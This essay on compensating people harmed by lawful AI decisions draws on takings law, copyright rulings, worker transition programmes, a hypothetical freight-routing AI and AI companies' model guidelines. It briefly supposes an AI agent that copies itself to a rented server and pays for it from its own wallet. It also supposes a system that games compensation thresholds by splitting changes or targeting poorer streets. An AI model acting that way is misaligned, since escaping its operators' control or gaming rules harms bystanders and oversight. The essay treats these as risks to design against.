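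Some harms would also be too large for any company to pay for. If a disaster that killed a thousand people would already bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care whether it kills a million. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have been catastrophic. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and a company and its insurers could pay up to $10 billion each time, these awards could make companies take into account a loss of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion, and Weil acknowledges that his proposal would then do little to prevent the worst disasters.

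The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of near miss he has in mind, since the agents did something their developer had not intended and revealed a larger danger. But a court can award punitive damages only if someone brings a suit that allows them, and Hugging Face decided not to sue. Courts might also have to extend strict liability to cover this case, because they usually limit it to injuries and physical damage to property.

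Every form of liability requires someone to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bill from a wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such an agent, but if one existed, its victims might have no owner to sue. A public fund could pay them, just as a state fund could have paid Vicki Baker for the damage to her house.

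Strict liability comes closer to the Takings Clause than the senators' bills do, because a developer would pay even if it had done nothing wrong. But Weil mainly wants to prevent harm. He rejects the model of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to recover money but caps what the industry owes. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims, because it gives a company less reason to prevent disasters that would cause more damage than the cap covers.

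### Books that were bought and books that were pirated

AI companies train their models on huge numbers of books, articles, songs and pictures, usually without asking the people who made them. American copyright law allows some copying without permission or payment as *fair use*. Judges mainly consider whether the copier has made something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

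In June 2025, in a case brought by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that buying printed books, scanning them and training a model on them was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. Courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a trial over that many books could have cost the company from $360 million to $72 billion.

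The settlement compensates authors for the piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic owed nothing to an author whose book it had bought second-hand, scanned and used for training, although the model may have learned just as much from that book as from a pirated one.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but for different reasons. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they had not produced evidence of this harm. Alsup had rejected the argument about competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well will create more competing authors.

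Their disagreement affects everyone whose work AI companies use. A novelist normally has no claim against a rival who takes her readers, just as the owners of the Charles River Bridge had none over the new bridge. Chhabria would let her recover if the rival copied her book to build its product. In another 2025 case, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a legal publisher's summaries of court decisions to build a competing research tool. That tool did not generate text as a chatbot does. A federal appeals court agreed to review his decision.

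Copyright owners with more bargaining power have obtained licences. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno, another AI music company, the next month. Also in November, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and could reproduce them.

Legislatures could choose between the two rules that Calabresi and Melamed describe. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would move towards a property rule. It would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without consent and let people sue them, according to Hawley's office. A liability rule would let companies use the works if they paid a set price. American law already works this way for cover versions, where anyone may record a released song if they pay a rate set by a panel of judges.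 In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a similar system for AI training.

### When a government does the copying

A copyright owner can make an argument closer to just compensation when a government copies her work. Copyright is property, and a government that uses her photograph without permission has taken some of her control over it for a public purpose. She could compare her loss to that of the growers in *Cedar Point*, who lost only part of their right to keep people off their land.

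Congress has largely settled the matter for copying by the federal government. The copyright owner cannot get an injunction, but she can sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same rule applies when a contractor copies the work for the government with its consent.

States are harder to sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress had not validly removed their immunity from copyright claims. The photographer Jim Olive tried the takings argument after the University of Houston used his aerial photo of the city without permission. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the copying was not a per se taking, because Olive still owned the copyright and could license the photo to others. Owners in his position are left to argue for a taking under the *Penn Central* test.

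The argument would matter if a state agency trained its own model on protected works. It does not help an author against private companies such as Anthropic or Meta.

### A translator whose clients switch to AI

Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year until her clients start using an AI system instead. She has no claim against the system's developer unless it copied her work illegally. She has no claim against her former clients either, because the law doesn't treat customers or expected wages as her property. Strict liability would not help her, since it covers accidents and her loss comes from the system working well.

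If she was an employee, she could receive unemployment insurance. A state that paid $500 a week for 26 weeks would give her $13,000, a little over a fifth of her yearly salary. A large employer must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or pay wages for the missing days. If she was self-employed, as many translators are, she would normally receive neither unemployment insurance nor the notice or wages.

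The United States has sometimes done more for workers who lose their jobs because of a lawful change in policy. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, workers who lost their jobs to imports could receive training and longer income support. Some older workers who took lower-paid jobs could also receive half the difference in wages, up to a limit. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

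Workers had to show that imports had contributed importantly to their layoffs. Showing the cause would be harder in a programme for AI, because a company may adopt AI, lose a contract and cut costs in the same month that it dismisses staff. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem by paying whatever the reason for the layoff. This keeps what Michelman called settlement costs low, but it does not charge the losses specifically to the companies that gain from AI.

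Senator Mark Warner's proposed National Workforce Transition Fund would connect the two more closely. Crowell & Moring report that revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres would finance it, presumably through changes to their tax deductions. The fund would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff. Warner and Senator Mike Rounds have also proposed a commission to recommend how Congress should support workers as AI changes the job market. Neither proposal would measure the translator's losses and repay them, so she might get free retraining but nothing to replace her income during it.

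### Taking half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger remedy in 2026, in which the federal government would take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies. He argues that the public should share the wealth AI creates because AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge and the companies took people's creative work without permission or payment.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Somin argues that taking half the stock in AI firms would itself be a taking, because stock is private property and the government would be confiscating it outright. Taking only half would still require compensation, just as taking a strip of Jean Loretto's roof did. Sanders calls the plan a one-time tax, but Somin replies that a government could use that label to take half of anyone's house.

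Somin acknowledges that the line between a tax and a taking is not always clear, but his case is strong here because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as money. A tax on profits leaves the owners in charge, while a government with half the shares could have a decisive say in how the business is run.

Somin also points out that the plan would not compensate the people whose work the companies used, because the stock would go to the government. He thinks writers and artists should sue for damages instead. Suing would help the authors whose books Anthropic pirated but, under Alsup's ruling, not those whose books it bought. Sanders's broader argument, by contrast, applies too widely. It could justify taking half of a publisher or a drug company too, because almost every business relies on knowledge that other people produced.

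The government could meet Somin's constitutional objection by paying for the stock. Half of a company worth $500 billion would cost taxpayers about $250 billion. The public would gain control of the company and a share of its future profits, but the purchase would not immediately transfer wealth from shareholders to the public. Congress could raise money for authors and displaced workers more simply by taxing the companies' profits, which the Takings Clause does not prevent.

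## What would a takings rule for AI systems require?

A legislature could require AI companies to pay for harm they cause lawfully, as governments must when they take land, but the writers who connect takings law with AI mostly discuss other problems.

### Takings law in the debate about AI

Some writers use takings law to defend AI companies, as in the dispute over Bernie Sanders's plan to take half their stock. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) warns that rules forcing developers to publish trade secrets could violate the Constitution. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish "high-level" information about their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing it.

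Others want to protect the people whose work AI companies copy, but they direct their arguments at governments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a law letting developers train on existing works without a licence could be an acquisition of property, for which Australia's constitution requires the government to provide "just terms". *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) complains that the US government has adopted the industry's case for training without payment, and that this leaves publishers to finance America's AI race.

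Governments also use AI. *Advancing Computation Of Just Compensation* (2025) considers whether AI could value condemned property more accurately than appraisers do. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that states must answer for constitutional violations by the AI systems they deploy.

Vipra comes closer to asking what AI companies owe in *AI automation is enclosure*. Enclosure fenced off land that villagers had shared. Vipra argues that AI firms are similarly enclosing people's intellectual capacity, unilaterally and without compensation, and proposes a data rent modelled on ground rent. But such a rent compensates the public in general, whereas just compensation goes to the person who lost something.

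Nobody seems to have applied takings law to an AI system whose lawful and useful decision ruins a bystander, so any rule for that case has to be inferred from the law on governments.

### Twenty shops and fifty thousand drivers

Suppose a company's AI system directs all the freight in a region and moves the trucks to a different road. The table shows the effects by year.

| Who | Number | Gain or loss each | Total |
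|---|---|---|---|
| The company and its customers | | | +$10,000,000 |
| Shops on the old road | 20 | −$100,000 | −$2,000,000 |
| Drivers delayed by the trucks | 50,000 | −$4 | −$200,000 |
| Everyone | | | +$7,800,000 |

The change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winners could cover the $2.2 million of losses and still be $7.8 million better off. Nobody has been careless or broken a rule.

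Takings reasoning favours paying the shops. A loss of $100,000 a year could close a small business, and few other people bear a comparable loss. The losses are also cheap to verify. If an accountant charges $5,000 to check each shop's books, Michelman's settlement costs total $100,000, or a twentieth of one year's losses. Refusing to pay would worry all the other shopkeepers in the region, since the system might abandon their roads next.

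Paying the drivers makes much less sense. If each claim cost $15 to process, the company would spend $750,000 on processing to hand out $200,000. The drivers may also recover their losses through lower prices. If half of the $10 million saving reaches a million residents this way, each gains $5 a year, more than the $4 a driver loses. A driver could reasonably accept a practice of not paying for such delays, as long as the system doesn't keep sending the trucks past the same people.

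One could object that truckers still buy coffee, so shops on the new road may gain much of what the old ones lose. The old shops' loss is also only a side effect, like the loss to motels bypassed by an expressway, so on one reading of the Armstrong principle the company owes them nothing.

The objection shows that charging the company $2 million a year would overstate the harm to society, but it is a less convincing reason to leave twenty owners with the whole loss. The region could also raise money by charging the shops that gain, much as towns charge property owners for a new pavement.

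Neither group would probably receive compensation under existing law. The Takings Clause does not bind a private freight company that uses no public authority. Even if a state highway department ran the system, a court would probably find that it had taken no property, because nobody owns passing trade. Brady (2018), in *The Damagings Clauses*, counts twenty-seven state constitutions that also require payment for "damaging" or "injuring" property, and traces these clauses to the rapid building of infrastructure around the start of the twentieth century. Such a clause might help the shop owners against a state, but they would still have to show that losing the trucks damaged their property even though the road outside remained open.

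Tort law would not help much either. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) names personal injury and property damage as the harms that all liability regimes compensate. The shops have suffered neither, and the drivers have only lost time.

### A rule in five parts

A takings rule that covered the shops would have to settle five things.

1. **What triggers payment.** The operator's system knowingly imposes a heavy loss on a few identifiable people to benefit others, and they have no practical way to refuse.
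2. **How to measure the loss.** Each person receives what she loses after taking reasonable steps to adapt.
3. **Who pays.** The business that operates the system and gains from the decision pays, using money it has set aside beforehand.
4. **Who decides.** A public body independent of the company decides whether the change may go ahead, and a court or tribunal sets the payment.
5. **What payment can never license.** No payment permits the company to kill, injure or confine people, or to impose other losses that money cannot repair.

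The trigger has to exclude ordinary competition. If one small haulier among fifty chose a different road, it should owe the shops nothing, but the system in the example decides for the whole region, as a highway department would. A translator whose clients switch to AI would not qualify for compensation, because each client made a separate choice and no single operator imposed the loss on her.

The rule should define a "heavy" loss with a number, such as 10% of a person's or business's yearly income. Any threshold excludes losses just below it, as the total-loss rule in *Lucas* does. A system could learn to stop at 9.9%, or to split one large change into five small ones. The rule should therefore add up the losses that the same system causes the same person over several years.

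### What a shop is worth without the trucks

If buyers of roadside shops expect a 10% return, a permanent loss of $100,000 a year lowers the price of a shop by about $1 million. But suppose an owner could move to the new road for $150,000 and then earn only $20,000 a year less than before. At the same rate, that yearly loss is worth $200,000, so her losses would total $350,000. Paying each of the twenty owners $350,000 would cost $7 million, less than the change saves in a year.

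Someone who opens a shop on the old road after the company announces the change should get nothing for the lost trade. Otherwise people would have a reason to build there at the company's expense, as with the workshop in the path of a road.

Market prices leave out an owner's attachment to her shop, and voluntary agreements may not reveal it either. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI systems can respond to what people want while also persuading them and changing their choices. If the company's system negotiates with the shopkeepers and they accept $100,000, their agreement is weak evidence that they lost no more than that. The tribunal should check such settlements or pay for the owners to have their own advisers.

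Ruan also observes that work gives people a social role and a structure for their time as well as an income. A café owner who loses the fifty yards of tarmac outside may lose $350,000 in trade, and may also lose touch with truckers they know by name. Adding a fixed percentage to the compensation, as Michigan does for homes, would acknowledge this kind of loss without requiring a judge to measure it.

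### Harms that no payment permits

Suppose the new route would also delay ambulances and cause one extra death every two years. A system that valued a life at $10 million would count this as a loss of $5 million a year. Adding the other losses of $2.2 million would bring the total to $7.2 million, which is less than the $10 million saving, so the system would move the trucks.

Ruan's theory gives a reason to reject this calculation. It defines value as a lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish, within social and planetary limits, and treats it as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", meaning that once a person falls below some minimum of health or freedom, extra income elsewhere doesn't make up for it. The freight company would have to keep the ambulances on time, no matter how much it offered the families of people who would otherwise die.

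A complete ban on risk would be unworkable, because trucks on public roads will eventually kill someone. A region accepts some of that risk when it sets a speed limit. The fifth part of the rule should therefore let the public body decide which risks are acceptable for everyone, but stop the company from buying an exception. Ruan's article supports such minimums, but it is conceptual and leaves their formal calibration for later, so it gives no figure for how long an ambulance may be delayed.

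### Duties for companies and limits for systems

An AI system ordinarily has no bank account that a court can reach, so the duty to pay has to fall on companies. The operator should fund or insure its likely payments, give an outside tribunal the system's forecasts and records, and accept the tribunal's decisions. A developer that only sold the software would share the cost if its product hid the losses from the operator.

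The system needs limits on its conduct that apply before any compensation is paid. One is that it must not treat the ability to pay as permission to impose a loss. If an engineer simply added compensation to the costs that the system tries to minimise, the system would impose any loss that cost less to compensate than it saved, and it would look for people whose losses were cheap to compensate.

Imagine two streets with a hundred houses each. Truck noise would lower the value of every house by 5%. The houses on one street are worth $500,000 each, so compensation there would cost $2.5 million. On the other they are worth $100,000 each, so it would cost $500,000. The system would always choose the poorer street, even though the noise is the same on both.

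The system should also report concentrated losses before it acts. It may be able to predict that twenty shops will lose their trade, a loss the company's managers might never notice. The report should cover people who have no contract with the company, since they are the least likely to hear about the change in time to object.

Finally, the system should leave the decision to an accountable human body. It must not begin the change as a trial that the region comes to depend on before the body decides, much as Atlantic Cement built its plant before its neighbours took it to court. In an emergency, such as a collapsed bridge, the system could move the trucks at once, and the public body would review the decision afterwards.

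If the public body takes three months to decide whether to grant permission, the company and its customers lose $2.5 million in savings, which is more than the shops and drivers would lose in a year. For changes that are easy to reverse, the region might copy Texas and let the company go ahead once it has deposited the likely payment. The public body could then concentrate on the few changes that would close businesses for good.

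### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies already publish guidance on how their models should treat people who are not their customers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The comparison fits the freight case, where the company is the client and the shopkeepers are the people the codes would protect. But contractors don't usually write their own safety codes, and no such code covers moving freight from one road to another.

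Anthropic lists eight factors for weighing a possible harm, including its likelihood, how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Financial harm to third parties counts. Compensation for the people harmed is not one of the factors. Claude can therefore apply the list without treating payment as permission to cause harm, and without asking whether anyone will be paid.

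Anthropic also considers widespread harms generally worse than contained ones. Under takings reasoning, concentrated harms are often worse, because fifty thousand people can each bear $4 more easily than twenty people can each bear $100,000. Severity is a separate factor on the list and should lead Claude to notice the shops, but no factor covers how unequally a decision spreads its costs.

Other parts of the document fit the proposed limits better. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes on its own judgment than for actions someone requested, which would matter if the system came up with the new route itself. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. But the hierarchy of parties whose instructions Claude follows does not include bystanders like the shopkeepers. Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls the wider problem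 a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to set the principles for AI behaviour. The document covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, so a model built specially for freight might follow different rules.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a structure of five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. Both values apply here because the shops' losses are foreseeable and affect their owners. As Newsroom America describes them, none of the five values concerns compensation.

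Under a more specific principle in the Model Spec, models should control and communicate side effects, which could cover a warning about the shops. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the update moved this principle from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level. The shopkeepers cannot rely on the warning if a freight company can switch it off.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Even a model that followed either document perfectly could not make its operator pay. A legislature would have to impose a duty to pay, or a region could write one into the contract that lets the company run its freight.

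### Can the winners afford to compensate the losers?

The five-part rule leaves out the translator and everyone else whose work AI does more cheaply. Taxes and transfers could help them without requiring each person to file a claim. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* explains that if markets are perfect and redistribution costs little, technical progress can always make everyone better off. But if redistribution costs too much, compensating the losers may be impossible, and they will have good reason to oppose the progress.

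*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models which taxes would make AI adoption a Pareto improvement for workers. It divides workers into three groups. *Substitutable* workers, such as translators and routine coders, do work that AI can also do. *Complementary* workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI but are also useful elsewhere. The third group, which includes doctors and teachers, uses AI without building it or competing with it.

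In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for the first group in producing ordinary goods. While employers use both, a unit of AI has to cost the same as the worker it replaces, so the worker's wage falls as AI gets cheaper. The engineers' wages rise, because other industries have to compete with AI companies to hire them. During this transition, the model's equations imply that

wage of complementary workers ÷ wage of substitutable workers = (Φ × A)^(1/α)

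where A is the productivity of AI production, α is the weight of complementary labour in building AI, and Φ is a constant that depends on α. If both kinds of labour matter equally in building AI, α and Φ are both ½. The engineers then earn four times as much as the translators when A is 4, and sixteen times as much when A is 8. The number of workers in each group makes no difference.

Total output grows during the transition, so there is enough to compensate the translators. If the government only wants to keep their consumption at its old level, the necessary tax on complementary workers first rises and then falls. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

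| Stage | Total wages of complementary workers | Fall in total wages of substitutable workers | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $120 billion | $6 billion | 5% |
| Middle | $200 billion | $30 billion | 15% |
| Late | $800 billion | $40 billion | 5% |

If the government instead wants every group to gain equally from AI, the rate has to keep rising, because the gap between wages keeps growing.

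Jackson and Kanik quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects the answer to involve taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies. In the competitive version of their model, the companies make no profit to tax, so the money comes from the people who build AI. A monopolist keeps the price of AI high, which slows adoption and displaces fewer workers but leaves less to share. A tax on its profits cannot cover the losses by itself early on, but it can later.

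These results depend on strong assumptions. People in the model work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. Substitutable workers always find another job at a lower wage, and all the workers in a group are alike. A real translator might spend a year unemployed, or be too old to retrain. A transfer that restored the average translator's income would leave her worse off, so the policy could be a Pareto improvement across groups and still harm some of their members.

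### Paying creators and displacing them

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which compensation makes a company less careful about imposing losses, although it should have the opposite effect. In the paper's model, a platform sells pictures by two human creators, one better than the other, and pictures made by an AI trained on their work. Each customer can buy a creator's picture or ask the AI for one that matches her taste exactly. If a creator leaves, the platform loses her training data.

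The table applies the model to invented figures for 1,000 customers whose tastes are spread evenly. A customer with matching taste values a picture by the weaker creator at $40 and one by the better creator at $80. Every customer values an AI picture at $60. Creators get half the revenue from their own sales. If the platform has to pay for training data, the creators also get half the revenue from AI pictures, split equally between them. The weaker creator leaves unless she earns the $1,500 she needs to cover her costs.

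| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $30 | $70 |
| Price of an AI picture | $60 | $60 |
| Pictures sold by the weaker creator | 100 | 0 |
| Pictures sold by the better creator | 500 | 100 |
| AI pictures sold | 400 | 900 |
| Weaker creator's income before costs | $1,500 | $13,500 |
| Better creator's income before costs | $7,500 | $17,000 |
| Platform's income | $33,000 | $30,500 |
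| Customers' gain above what they pay | $13,000 | $500 |

If the platform doesn't pay creators for data, it has to keep their pictures cheap enough for the weaker creator to sell 100 of them. Otherwise she would leave and take her data with her. Once it pays her for data, she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform can then charge $70 for creators' pictures and steer most customers to the AI, which is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators earn more, and the total gain rises from $55,000 to $61,500, but customers lose nearly everything they used to gain.

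Whether this is good for the weaker creator depends on what she wanted. She is much better off if she sold pictures only for the money, but if she wanted people to choose her pictures, the platform's money can only help her pursue a different goal, which Goodin calls "ends-displacing" compensation.

The platform protected her sales only because it needed her to stay. A company that has already copied a million books does not need any one novelist to stay, so paying her would not give it the same reason to change its prices. The effect also weakens if customers have to work hard to get the picture they want from the AI. And if the platform pays each creator according to how much her data improves the AI, a weak creator may earn too little to stay.

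Giving creators a right to refuse would not necessarily protect their sales. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", which would let creators license their works for AI training. This is closer to a property rule than a fixed levy is. But in Luo and colleagues' model, creators can opt out when the platform pays for data, and they contribute anyway because they earn more by doing so.

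### A company without voters

A state can spread the cost of a taking among taxpayers, and voters can remove the officials who ordered it. A freight company has shareholders and customers instead. This difference helps the analogy in one respect, because Levinson's doubts about whether paying compensation deters governments hardly apply to a for-profit company. The company can also recover the money from the customers who benefit from cheaper freight, which may be fairer than a general tax.

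The company lacks authority. Abiri notes that a team in San Francisco determined Claude's values, though people use it in dozens of countries. The shopkeepers could not vote for or against the people who designed the freight system, and compensation does not change that. Leaving the decision to a regional authority gives them some say if they live in the region.

Suppose six of the twenty shops are across a national border. The authority's voters would gain from ignoring those shops' owners, and a court in the owners' country may have no power over the company. The authority could make paying foreign owners' claims a condition of its permission, but it has little political reason to do so. A treaty would be more reliable but slower. Future generations are even harder to include. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that they cannot penalise companies or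 stop them from causing harm.

### Losses without a price

The shops' losses are easy to handle because accountants know how to value lost trade. *The Compensation Constraint and the Scope of the Takings Clause* suggests that courts can apply the clause only where established valuation techniques can determine the payment. An AI rule could cover lost wages as well as property and still meet this condition. If a shop closes, anyone can calculate its three employees' lost wages from their payslips.

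Other harms have no such price. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the example of lower trust in online sources, a harm so diffuse that it may be hard to hold any one company responsible. A rule that pays individuals for measurable losses would do little about this harm. A legislature would have to restrict the conduct, or charge companies without trying to repay everyone affected, as Heller and Krier suggest for some government acts.

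Dropping the requirement of property also brings back the problem that worried Holmes in *Mahon*, because almost every decision changes what somebody earns. The proposed rule relies on the 10% threshold and the exclusion of ordinary competition to limit claims, as the definition of property does for governments, and they might do this badly. A shop that lost 11% of its income would have a claim while its neighbour that lost 9% would not, and both would hire lawyers to argue about whether their losses met the threshold.

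### Companies too poor to pay, or rich enough not to care

A government can normally raise taxes to pay a large award, but a company can go bankrupt, and some AI harms may be too large for either the company or its insurer to cover. Requiring a deposit solves this for the shops, whose losses the operator can estimate in advance, but not for a disaster that nobody predicted.

A shared fund could cover part of that gap, and young companies with little cash could contribute shares instead. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes a one-time tax that generative AI firms would pay in shares. A company worth $2 billion could contribute $20 million by giving up 1% of its stock. The fund would have to hold shares in many companies or sell them early, because shares in the company that caused a disaster may be worthless by the time the victims claim.

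Requiring payment can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $7 million deposit is a small sum for a large technology company, but it could keep a start-up out of the freight business. The problem is worse for training data. At $3,000 a book, the rate in Anthropic's piracy settlement, half a million books would cost $1.5 billion. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) cites the Federal Trade Commission's warning that a few companies controlling training data could distort competition. It also notes that Ross Intelligence, the legal research start-up, first tried to get a licence from Westlaw, the service it wanted to compete with.

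The freight rule partly avoids this problem, because a start-up that runs ten trucks cannot impose a heavy loss on anyone by changing its route. Small operators could also pool their insurance. But a start-up that grows large enough to run a region's freight faces the full cost, while the existing company may have paid off its own claims years ago.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents and replace long-standing principles with brittle rules. A freight statute would be less exposed to this criticism if it applied to anyone who controls a region's freight. The twenty shopkeepers lose the same $100,000 a year whether an AI system or a human dispatcher plans the routes.
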